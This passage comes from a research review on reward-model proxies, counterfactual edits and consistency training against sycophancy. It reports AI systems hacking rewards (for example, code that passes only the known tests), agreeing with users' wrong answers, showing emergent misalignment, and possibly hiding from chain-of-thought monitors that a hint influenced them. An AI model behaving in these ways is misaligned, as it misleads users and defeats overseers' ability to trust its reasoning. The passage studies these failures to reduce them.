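Each word appears once with each verdict, so no single word predicts the verdict. A model can learn what the words mean, or it can memorize the four phrases. If it memorizes them, it will call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the phrases as well would require adding each one again with the opposite verdict, such as "very good" with a negative one, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the information in a data set. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether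 some intermediate amount of balancing would remove every proxy and keep enough information.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing every such correlation is desirable. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no other information should assume so. Augmentation caused a similar problem for objects in their usual orientation, where it discarded useful evidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some proxies and can improve generalization, so their argument still allows for pairs aimed at particular proxies.

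### Edits written by language models

Language models have made it possible to produce edits with much less work. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asked GPT-4o for the smallest change that reverses a sentence's sentiment, with "I love this movie" and "I dislike this movie" as the example. The new difficulty is knowing whether an edit has worked. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues had 90 people check samples of edits by five open models. The people judged that only 42% to 73% of the film-review edits had changed the sentiment, depending on the model and the prompting method. Automatic checks were unreliable, and even the best judge model's estimate of the success rate differed from the human figure by 23 percentage points on average. Most judge models accepted too many film-review edits.

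In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had a language model revise each edit until a trained classifier changed its prediction. They tried six kinds of feedback to guide the revisions. The table shows the accuracy of models trained with edits from a 7-billion-parameter model, and of models trained with human edits. The natural language inference results are for edited hypotheses.

| Source of the added edits | Original reviews (%) | Human-edited reviews (%) | Original inference pairs (%) | Human-edited inference pairs (%) |
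|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.93 | 50.09 | 40.87 | 33.85 |
| People | 92.73 | 91.26 | 58.40 | 56.95 |
| Language model | 87.93–93.07 | 71.09–90.91 | 37.47–44.13 | 33.79–36.88 |

On film reviews, the best machine edits were about as good as human ones. The models trained without edits had only half as many examples, so some of the gain from editing may come from the extra data. On inference, human edits helped a great deal, but machine edits hardly helped at all. When the language model edited premises instead, accuracy was lower than with no edits. Machine edits may have done worse on inference because changing a classifier's prediction does not guarantee that the true label has changed. Inference also has three labels, so even a changed label may not be the intended one. The paper describes human edits as marginally better, which is accurate only for the reviews.

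*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) got better results on inference by targeting known cues. In SNLI, all 1,784 hypotheses containing "nobody is" were contradictions. GPT-5-mini rewrote only the premises of examples with such phrases, so that each phrase appeared equally often with two conflicting labels. A panel of models had to approve every edit unanimously. Training a small classifier on 14,631 of these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples, raised its consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary examples fell about a point, to 88.4%. The test pairs came from the same procedure and contained the same kind of phrases, so the result does not show that the classifier stopped using other cues.

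Other researchers have tried to overcome the lack of variety by allowing larger edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) found that looser machine edits could beat minimal human ones in some settings. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) has a language model break a text into short statements, change those that determine the label, keep those that contain suspected proxies, and write a new text from the result. This raised BERT's accuracy on human-edited film reviews from 52.3% to 87.2%, but only from 70.2% to 75.8% on human-edited inference pairs. A model trained on IMDb reviews and tested on another set of film reviews scored 63.2 without added data and 83.2 with CoBA's, on a scale where 50 is chance. With data from a method that generates varied text without considering proxies, the score was 83.0, so variety may account for most of that gain.

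These studies mainly trained small classifiers, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that few researchers have used such edits to fine-tune large language models. Larger models can still learn proxies. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. A model with 13 billion parameters completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern from another subject. Replacing key words with their opposites barely affected its answers as long as the pattern stayed the same. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters behaved similarly. Shaib and colleagues recommend varying the sentence patterns within each subject. Editors who change as few words as possible will rarely do this.

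## Reward models trained on improved, worsened and irrelevant answers

A reward model also judges text, but developers use its scores to train another model. They first train the reward model to predict which of two answers to the same question people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then train a language model to get high scores from it. If the reward model has learned a proxy for quality, the language model can learn to produce the proxy, a failure known as reward hacking.

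Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. The model gives answer A to question Q a score r(Q, A), and the probability that a person prefers A₁ to A₂ is

P(A₁ ≻ A₂ | Q) = σ(r(Q, A₁) − r(Q, A₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scored answer has a 73% probability, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

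A reward model can use anything that tends to differ between preferred and rejected answers to predict which one people prefer. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs. A model that can measure only length does best by scoring the longer answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A model that can also measure quality will still give length some weight if its measure of quality is imperfect and good answers tend to be long. Lists, polite phrases and agreement with the user can become proxies for quality in the same way. Whether a proxy raises or lowers the score depends on the data. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, found that standard reward models for maths problems gave longer solutions lower scores.

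As one remedy, *RRM* (2024) adds comparisons between an answer to the question and a random answer to a different question, labelling the relevant answer as better. The random answer may be longer or more neatly formatted, so these pairs weaken the link between form and preference. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the approach effective. But the two answers differ in topic, so these pairs teach a model little about choosing between two relevant answers.

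### One question through Crome

Crome, a method from Google DeepMind, edits the answers to each question instead. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues applied it to about 60,000 preference pairs in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). In one pair, the user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Both answers list greenhouse gases and changes in land use. The preferred answer explains that the gases trap heat and adds that there are other causes. The rejected one leaves this out and refers to a "Table 1" that does not exist.

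Crome first prompts a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to list five attributes that should matter for this question. The list was accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Format matters here because the user asked for a table, although it is a proxy for quality in many other questions.

Gemini then worsens the preferred answer on one attribute at a time and improves the rejected answer in the same way. To make the preferred answer less accurate, it wrote that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". To worsen the format, it removed the table. Each edited answer forms a sensitivity pair with its original, and the edited answer is labelled as better only if the edit was an improvement. A language model separately checks whether the edit clearly changed the chosen attribute and left the others alone. Nine of the ten edits passed, and the one that failed was meant to make the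 rejected answer more concise.

The preferred answer also states that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, when it usually reflects more. Crome only worsens preferred answers and improves rejected ones, so it doesn't correct such mistakes.

An edit can also change a proxy. The more accurate version of the rejected answer is longer than the original, so this pair alone could teach a model that longer answers are better. Crome therefore attaches pairs of answers, both original and edited, to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in the later version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, give the example of two answers about a Renaissance comedy attached to a question about standards for connecting computers. Neither answer is any use, so neither should score higher. For a score gap of Δ, the loss on a tie is

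−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 for a gap of 2.

Finally, Crome filters the new pairs with a standard reward model trained on the original data. It keeps an edited pair if this model gave the better answer less than an 80% chance of being preferred, and it keeps a tie if the model gave either answer more than a 70% chance. The final data set, including the original pairs, is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

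### What the ties can rule out

Nobody has to list the proxies to make these ties. Suppose a reward model's score is

r(Q, A) = q(Q, A) + s(A)

where q measures how well the answer meets the request and s is a bonus for some feature of the answer alone, such as its length. On an unrelated question, q is about zero for both answers, so the tie requires s(A₁) = s(A₂). This holds whatever feature s rewards, provided that the answers differ in it. The answers come from the training data, so they should differ in the same features that a reward model could have used as proxies there.

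The ties do not rule out a bonus for bullet points that applies only to relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues say that training on the ties leads a model that has come to reward bullet points to do so only when the content is relevant. Such a model would still prefer a relevant answer with bullet points to an equally good one without them. The sensitivity pairs don't rule out the bonus either, because it cancels out of the score gap if both versions of an answer have bullet points. Only other pairs count against it, such as original pairs in which the better answer has no bullet points.

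Srivastava and colleagues prove a more favourable result for an idealised model trained on perfectly edited answers. The error in its learned weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of proxies. A perfect edit leaves every proxy unchanged, so the edited pairs contain no evidence about how much weight a proxy should get. The proxies get none because the learner has an inductive bias towards the solution with the smallest total weight among those that fit, and the result depends on this bias. The proof does not cover the original pairs, in which the proxies do predict people's choices, or edits that change a proxy, such as the one that made the global warming answer longer.

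### Which pairs produced the gains

RewardBench is a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of three reward models ranked correctly, averaged over three training runs. All three models were built on the same 9-billion-parameter language model.

| Training data | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
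| Original pairs | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| With RRM's pairs | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| With Crome's pairs | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

For reward models that read both answers at once and choose one, Crome's gains over RRM were 5.3 points on average, 12.4 in safety and 7.1 in reasoning. The 2025 version of the paper gives slightly higher figures (5.4, 13.2 and 7.2), which match a single run. For models that score each answer separately, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, the average gain was 2.0 points, and accuracy on hard chat fell by 3.3 points. The safety gain was the most consistent, at 6 points or more for all three base models and both kinds of reward model.

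An ordinary test on held-out pairs from the original data set would not have shown the improvement. Crome scored 74.0% on those pairs, slightly below the standard model's 74.6% and RRM's 75.2%.

Srivastava and colleagues also trained models on different combinations of pairs. The next table shows each model's gain over RRM in percentage points. The last column shows gains on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's questions and answers in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases, typos and extra punctuation.

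| Pairs added to the original data | RewardBench average | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited answers only | 3.5 | −7.0 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| Edited answers and unrelated-question ties | 5.4 | 0.7 | 13.2 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Edited answers and ties between paraphrases | 3.3 | −7.6 | 13.6 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Edited answers and ties between answers with matched content | 3.4 | −5.3 | 13.8 | 4.5 | 12.5 |

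The edited answers alone produced the gains in safety and reasoning. Adding unrelated-question ties made up for a large loss on hard chat but slightly lowered the score on reWordBench, the test closest to what the ties are meant to teach. The ties that worked best on that test were made by rewriting a rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that all the tie variants beat edited answers alone, but on the RewardBench average, only the variants that included unrelated-question ties did.

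Results on reWordBench also varied widely around the average, depending on the type of alteration. Compared with RRM, Crome's full method raised accuracy by about 50 points for two kinds of "jailbreak" text, which is meant to get around a model's safety training. It lowered accuracy by 31 points when the alteration added the losing piece of code to the end of the winning one and vice versa.

The later version of the paper provides the best evidence on a single proxy, by testing length. Among 761 RewardBench pairs in which the better answer was at least 100 tokens shorter, the standard model ranked 63.5% correctly, RRM 67.7% and Crome 83.2%. Some of the short answers are probably refusals of harmful requests, where Crome does better anyway, so part of this lead may have little to do with length.

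### When the named attributes are wrong or incomplete

Crome needs a list of the attributes that matter, though not a list of proxies. To test how much this list matters, Srivastava and colleagues replaced the attributes with five common proxies: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Accuracy on RewardBench was clearly lower, as one would expect, because a pair that labels the longer answer as better teaches the proxy directly.

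Leaving out an attribute that matters should do less harm. Joshi and He's classifiers learned to ignore whatever editors left unchanged. But in a reward model that adds up a score for each feature, an unchanged feature cancels out when the two answers are compared, so the edited pair doesn't change that feature's weight. Training still emphasizes the missing attribute less than the named ones. Nobody seems to have tested this by removing one attribute at a time.

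Crome's results also depend on which language model names the attributes and edits the answers. With the weaker Gemma 3 27B, its RewardBench average was 85.2%, and its score on hard chat, 68.8%, was below RRM's. On a sample of 50 questions, Gemma and Gemini agreed on roughly three and a half of the five attributes on average.

Crome might simply transfer Gemini's judgement to the reward model. Gemini averaged 85.0% on RewardBench when used directly as a judge without a list of attributes, and the reward model trained on its edits averaged 87.9%. On safety, where the reward model gained most, the two were almost equal, at 86.3% and 87.0%, so much of that gain may have come from Gemini's existing knowledge.

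People sometimes disagree about what should matter. In one RewardBench pair, a user asks for help with a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. The benchmark counts a refusal as the better answer, but all three reward models preferred the answer that drafted the notice. Srivastava and colleagues call this a subjective boundary case. Another option is to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices, as Hwang et al. (2026) do in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. Their reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines on data unlike the training data.

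### Separating the factors inside the model

Yang and colleagues leave the data alone and change the reward model. Their method, CausalRM, takes the list of numbers by which a language model represents a question and answer, and splits it into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part. The score depends only on the causal part. Three further terms in the training objective shape the split:

- A penalty, called an information bottleneck, limits how much the causal part can retain.
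- A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so what the causal part drops has somewhere to go.
- An adversary tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.

CausalRM aims for counterfactual invariance, as with the film reviews, but its adversary could work against this. The adversary strips the non-causal part of anything that predicts preferences. If people tended to prefer long answers, that would include length, and the adversary would push it toward the part that determines the score. CausalRM adds no examples in which length and quality diverge, so it has to rely on inductive bias, mainly from the bottleneck.

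CausalRM still did well in tests. Its average score for maths solutions barely changed with their length. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues introduced a proxy by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. They tested the models on pairs in which the phrase was equally common in both kinds of answer. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on held-out dialogue fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and by 1.7 for CausalRM. InfoRM, an earlier method with a bottleneck but no split, lost 4.0 points, so the bottleneck may account for most of the protection. Yang and colleagues present this as a test of sycophancy, but using a fixed opening phrase is very different from agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion.

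### Whether the trained models behaved better

Better reward models mostly led to better answers, but the improvements were often smaller than the benchmark scores suggest. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With 32 answers to each RewardBench question, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice above RRM's 45.5% of the time, below it 22.0% of the time, and tied them otherwise. Crome also picked correct solutions to school maths problems slightly more often.

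Crome improved safety only slightly. With two answers to choose from, 32.8% of harmful requests got a harmful answer under the standard reward model and 32.2% under Crome. With 32 answers, the rates rose to 42.1% and 39.4%. Crome's lead was therefore less than 3 points, compared with almost 10 on RewardBench's safety pairs. Under both models, roughly 7.5% of harmless requests were refused with two answers and 6% with 32.

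Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to label pairs for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's. Adjusted for length, the win rate was 52.4% with the standard reward model, 56.2% with RRM and 59.9% with Crome. Without the adjustment, the win rate was higher with RRM (79.6%) than with Crome (78.5%), but the model trained with RRM also gave answers about a tenth longer. Crome therefore seems to have reduced the reward for length without removing it.

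The maths experiments by Yang and colleagues are a clearer test because the correct answers are known. The researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning with each of four reward models. GoalRM, a method by other researchers, learns representations that help tell preferred from rejected answers. The table shows averages in per cent for two tests similar to the training data.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Problems the trained model solved |
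|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9 |
| Standard | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 72.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 |

CausalRM gave the best result, but accuracy on pairs did not reliably predict the other results in the table. InfoRM ranked pairs almost as well as the standard model, yet training with it made the language model much worse at maths, as the scores it predicted diverged sharply from the share of correct solutions. GoalRM was only 0.4 points better than the standard model on pairs, but the language model trained with it solved almost 5 percentage points more of the problems. A language model keeps producing new answers during training, so it can find a proxy that a fixed set of pairs did not cover.

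## Training a model to give the same answer with and without a user's hint

Agreement with the user is one proxy a reward model can learn. A language model is sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. When someone asks a multiple-choice question and adds "I think the answer is B", the remark doesn't change which answer is correct, so it shouldn't change the model's answer. Adding the remark is therefore a symmetry of the task, and the two versions of the question form an invariance pair. This approach assumes that every hint is worthless as evidence, although users are sometimes right.

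In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before training on human preferences, which many researchers blame for sycophancy, the models already had at least 92% of their later score on three tests. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. A better reward model alone is therefore unlikely to eliminate sycophancy.

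An early remedy changed the training data, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on artificial examples in which the user's stated opinion was independent of the truth. The rule "agree with the user" gives many wrong answers on these examples, so it no longer fits the data. This method requires the correct answer to every training question, whereas consistency training uses the model's own response to the question without the hint.

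### What the methods match

Each method needs at least two versions of a prompt, usually a clean version x₀ and a version x with an added cue. A cue is text, such as a user's hint, that suggests an answer without giving valid evidence for it.

In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model first responds to the clean prompt. Fine-tuning then makes the same response y more probable after the prompt with the cue, by reducing the loss

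−log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x. This is ordinary augmentation, except that the label comes from the model. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, see an advantage in fresh labels. A fixed set of model answers goes out of date when developers change their guidelines, and answers from an older, weaker model can make a newer one worse.

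Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activity instead of its text. As a transformer processes a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. If h(x) is this list for a given layer and token, ACT reduces the average of

‖h(x) − h₀(x₀)‖²

over all layers and the tokens that both prompts end with. Here h₀ comes from the model before training. Including the earlier tokens made training unstable.

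Before training any model this way, Irpan and colleagues simulated a perfect result on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. When a prompt contained a wrong hint, they replaced the model's activations with those from the same prompt without the hint. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%, which is about as high as the figure can go. The model got 61% of the questions right without a hint, so even without the hint, it would pick a randomly chosen one of the three wrong options about 13% of the time.

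Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, match attention instead. For each token, an attention head divides its attention among the tokens so far, with shares that add up to 1. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares the shares P on the clean prompt with the shares Q on the prompt with the cue, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

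This is zero when the shares are identical and reaches log 2 when they don't overlap. The aim is to stop a hint from drawing attention away from the question. A related method, MLPCT, matches activity inside the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

BCT trains the model to match the full text of a response to a prompt without the hint. That response never mentions a hint, so BCT also trains the model not to mention hints, even on questions where the hint would not have changed the answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, worry that a model could keep following hints while leaving them out of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anyone monitoring that reasoning would then miss the hint's influence.

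Their alternative, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), matches only how often the model gives the suggested answer. The model responds to each version of a question many times. Let p be the share of responses that give the suggested answer when the cue is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response to the prompt with the cue by

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

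where T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the rates are 40% with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. When the two rates are equal, every reward is zero. The reward ignores the rest of the response, so the model is free to mention the hint.

On-policy consistency training, from Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changes who writes the training text. In BCT, the model learns from responses it wrote before training, without a hint. In use, it has to continue its own text, which may already have started to justify the hint. The on-policy method therefore has the current model respond to the prompt with the cue, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each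 token as if it had followed the clean prompt. The quantity to reduce for token yₜ is

δₜ = log π(yₜ | earlier tokens, x) − log π₀(yₜ | earlier tokens, x₀)

where π₀ is the frozen copy. If the answer "C" has a probability of 0.6 with the hint and 0.1 without it, δ is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes "C" less likely. If "D" has a probability of 0.3 with the hint and 0.8 without it, δ is about −1.0, and training makes "D" more likely.

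### How much the hint still mattered

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer. They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, again with the user suggesting a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer.

| Model | Before training (%) | BCT (%) | ACT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
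| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

The Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one then among the leading commercial models, improved by 3.2 points with BCT, while its gain with ACT was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini had less room to improve, but BCT still left most of the problem unsolved. Gemini got 90.3% of the questions right without hints, so a version that ignored hints would avoid the suggested answer about 97% of the time. That is about 11 points higher than its rate before training, and BCT gained only roughly 3 of those points.

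Fresh labels gave better results on this test. Fine-tuning Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo made it more sycophantic and lowered its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT. Direct preference optimisation, which trained Gemini to prefer its clean response to its hinted one, did even worse on sycophancy, with Gemini avoiding it 73.0% of the time.

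Three papers from 2026 report improvements on BCT. In one, Han and colleagues trained three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 14,222 pairs of prompts and tested them on 6,000 new pairs. On average, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. The new pairs had the same format as the training pairs, so these figures don't show how the models would respond to unfamiliar hints. When a prompt about inflation included the words "THE ANSWER IS C", the model trained with BCT argued for C, that inflation forces households to save more, while the on-policy model reasoned to the correct answer, that inflation discourages saving. BCT also caused some large losses of ability, including a 28-point drop on a maths test. On-policy training largely avoided these losses.

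Gautam and colleagues measured how much more often a model gives the suggested answer with the hint than without it. Averaged over five open models, AttCT reduced this effect to about 2% of its original size on held-out questions, and MLPCT reduced it to 19%. Both did much better than BCT. On hinted MMLU questions, ACT did best, reducing the effect to 3%. The researchers also trained Gemma 3 4B with one of the internal methods and copied a single activation from the middle of the trained model into the original. This reproduced 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where the hint had misled the original model, so the hint's influence seems to depend heavily on one part of the computation. No method they tried worked on Anthropic's sycophancy benchmark.

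Imran and colleagues tested whether resistance to one kind of cue carries over to others. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B on prompts containing an argument for a wrong answer, then tested the models on five other kinds of cue, including a plain suggestion and worked examples with wrong answers. BCT reduced cue-following more than RMCT on the kind of cue used in training. On the five new kinds, the two methods helped Llama equally, but only RMCT helped GPT-OSS on average. BCT made GPT-OSS much more likely to follow one of the new cues, the only one spread over several turns of conversation.

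As feared, after BCT both models were much less likely to mention a cue that had changed their answer. After RMCT, they mentioned new kinds of cue about as often as before or more often, although GPT-OSS mentioned the training cue less. RMCT needed 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT, but the model had to write 256 responses to each of the 64. RMCT's advantage may also be smaller than it first appeared. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports a repeat of the RMCT training in which the training cue still switched about 35% of answers to the suggested option, compared with 13% to 14% in the original logs. Part of the difference may come from how the second team loaded the trained weights.

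These results are more encouraging than those for rotated digits and reversed facts, because the symmetry carried over to new questions and, less reliably, to new cues. This may have been easier to learn because the models could already answer without a hint and only had to give the same answer with one. Training can also have unwanted effects on other behavior. Gautam and colleagues found that after MLPCT against sycophancy, Gemma 3 27B wrote responses that sounded more distressed when users kept rejecting its work. A judge's average frustration score rose from 4.50 to 5.91 out of 10.

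The newer methods are hard to rank because each paper compares its own method with BCT, and none compares AttCT, RMCT and on-policy training with one another. Most of these studies also found that consistency training made models comply with fewer harmful requests, though it sometimes also made them refuse more harmless ones.

### The case for self-consistency as a training goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers should make consistency a general goal of training. Standard training scores each response separately, but sycophancy may be invisible in any single response. It becomes clear only when one compares the model's answers to users with different opinions. They therefore propose scoring responses together, with a function φ that is 0 when the responses are consistent and −1 when they aren't. Training would maximise

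L + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

where L is the usual objective, written so that higher is better, and λ sets the weight of consistency. For sycophancy, x₁ and x₂ are the same question with different user preferences, and φ is −1 if the answers y₁ and y₂ differ in meaning. With other definitions of φ, the same objective covers the reversal curse, contradictory beliefs, and requests that differ only in their political side.

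They argue mainly that consistency is easier to specify than correct behaviour. A language model can judge whether two answers agree even if nobody has written a correct one. The training also only has to extend behaviour that the model already shows in some contexts. They hope that training on some consistency relations will teach a model to satisfy other such relations, as instruction tuning taught models to follow new kinds of instruction. The results for new cues partly support this hope, but those cues were all variations on one problem.

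Some of the same researchers applied the idea to a model's descriptions of itself in *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026). Language models imitated random samplers with various biases, then reported their own biases. Training the reports to agree with the behaviour raised the R² between reported and measured biases from 0.24 to 0.64 on new distributions, about as high as training on the true values did.

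Pres, Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy φ in useless ways. A model that gives the same evasive reply to every question never contradicts itself and gets a perfect score, which is why they keep L in the objective. A model can also be consistently wrong, and L will not prevent this if its training data is ambiguous.

### Models that had learned to agree

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this danger at AISI. They trained 108 models to misbehave, starting from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and then applied seven consistency methods. Some of the models hacked their rewards, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave more broadly. A third group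 relied on a spurious word in restaurant reviews, and a fourth was sycophantic.

The sycophantic models had learned from about 20 problems on greatest common divisors, a dataset based on earlier work by Azarbal and colleagues. In the training data, a user proposes an answer and the model confirms it, and the user is always right. Two rules fit these examples:

| The user says that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is | "Check the answer" | "Confirm the answer" | Where such cases appear |
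|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | agree | agree | training and test |
| 14 (wrong) | correct the user | agree | test only |

This data is ambiguous in the same way as the CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end. Confirming an answer skips the several steps of division needed to check it, so it isn't surprising that models tended to learn to confirm. If a few users in the training data had given wrong answers, the two rules would have led to different responses.

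BCT and ACT worked much as described above. The other five methods had the model produce new training labels for itself:

- Self-confidence takes three responses and keeps the one that the model considers most probable.
- Diverse decoding generates responses in three different ways and lets a separate ranking model choose.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer if it agrees with the model's answer in at least one other format.
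- Self-refinement has the model revise its first draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its response and puts the score in front of it.

A control used a single response, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, without scoring or selection. The table shows the share of runs in which the misbehaviour became rarer, with the average change in percentage points in brackets.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
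|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-view consistency | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 24% (+7.8) |
| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 24% (+6.0) |
| BCT | 95% (−48.5) | 95% (−17.5) | 35% (+10.0) |
| ACT | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−17.2) | 10% (+18.8) |
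| Control | 70% (−7.1) | 80% (−0.8) | 30% (−0.7) |

Consistency training tended to reduce reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increase sycophancy. It had no clear effect on the models that relied on a spurious word. The five methods that produce labels reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs. The remaining runs include some where sycophancy may not have changed, so the average change is a more reliable measure. On average, sycophancy increased under six of the seven methods.

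The large effects of BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models. In one of the paper's tables, models averaged 26% on MMLU after BCT and 28% after ACT, compared with about 52% after the other methods and 25% for guessing. A model that has lost most of its abilities will hack fewer rewards, and it can't correct a user's arithmetic. However, the paper's capability tables are inconsistent, so this explanation is uncertain.

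### Selection and self-made labels

Africa and Mani prove a result about how choosing the highest-scoring of k independent responses to a prompt affects the risk of misalignment. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen response is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and increasing k never lowers the risk. If η never rises, the reverse holds. This is because the chosen response is misaligned with probability E[η(highest score)], and the highest of k scores tends to rise with k.

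For example, suppose half of all responses get a high score, and 60% of the high-scoring responses and 40% of the rest are sycophantic. A random response is then sycophantic half the time. If we sample three responses and choose the one with the highest score, the chosen response has a high score with probability 7/8, so it is sycophantic with probability 7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.4 = 0.575. If both groups were equally sycophantic, choosing by score would not change the rate of sycophancy.

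In practice, η was close to flat for most methods and behaviours, so selection should have had little effect. Drawing more responses did not consistently help either. In a reward hacking test, self-rewarding worked best with one response and had no effect with eight. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the reduction came from training on self-generated text, which differs from the model's usual output even when the method does not choose among responses. The control supports this, since it reduced reward hacking more often than three of the five labelling methods.

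The control did not increase sycophancy on average, so selection or revision may have caused the increase. The evidence for this is weaker, because only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison, and most of the methods also sampled their responses more randomly than the control did.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle behaviours and strengthens coherent ones. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When Africa and Mani compared the responses of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts, the responses diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy, though comparing two models is an indirect way to measure how stable a behaviour is within one. The pattern also changed with model size. The labelling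 methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs on the 70-billion-parameter models, by 23 points on average.

### Why the two sets of results differ

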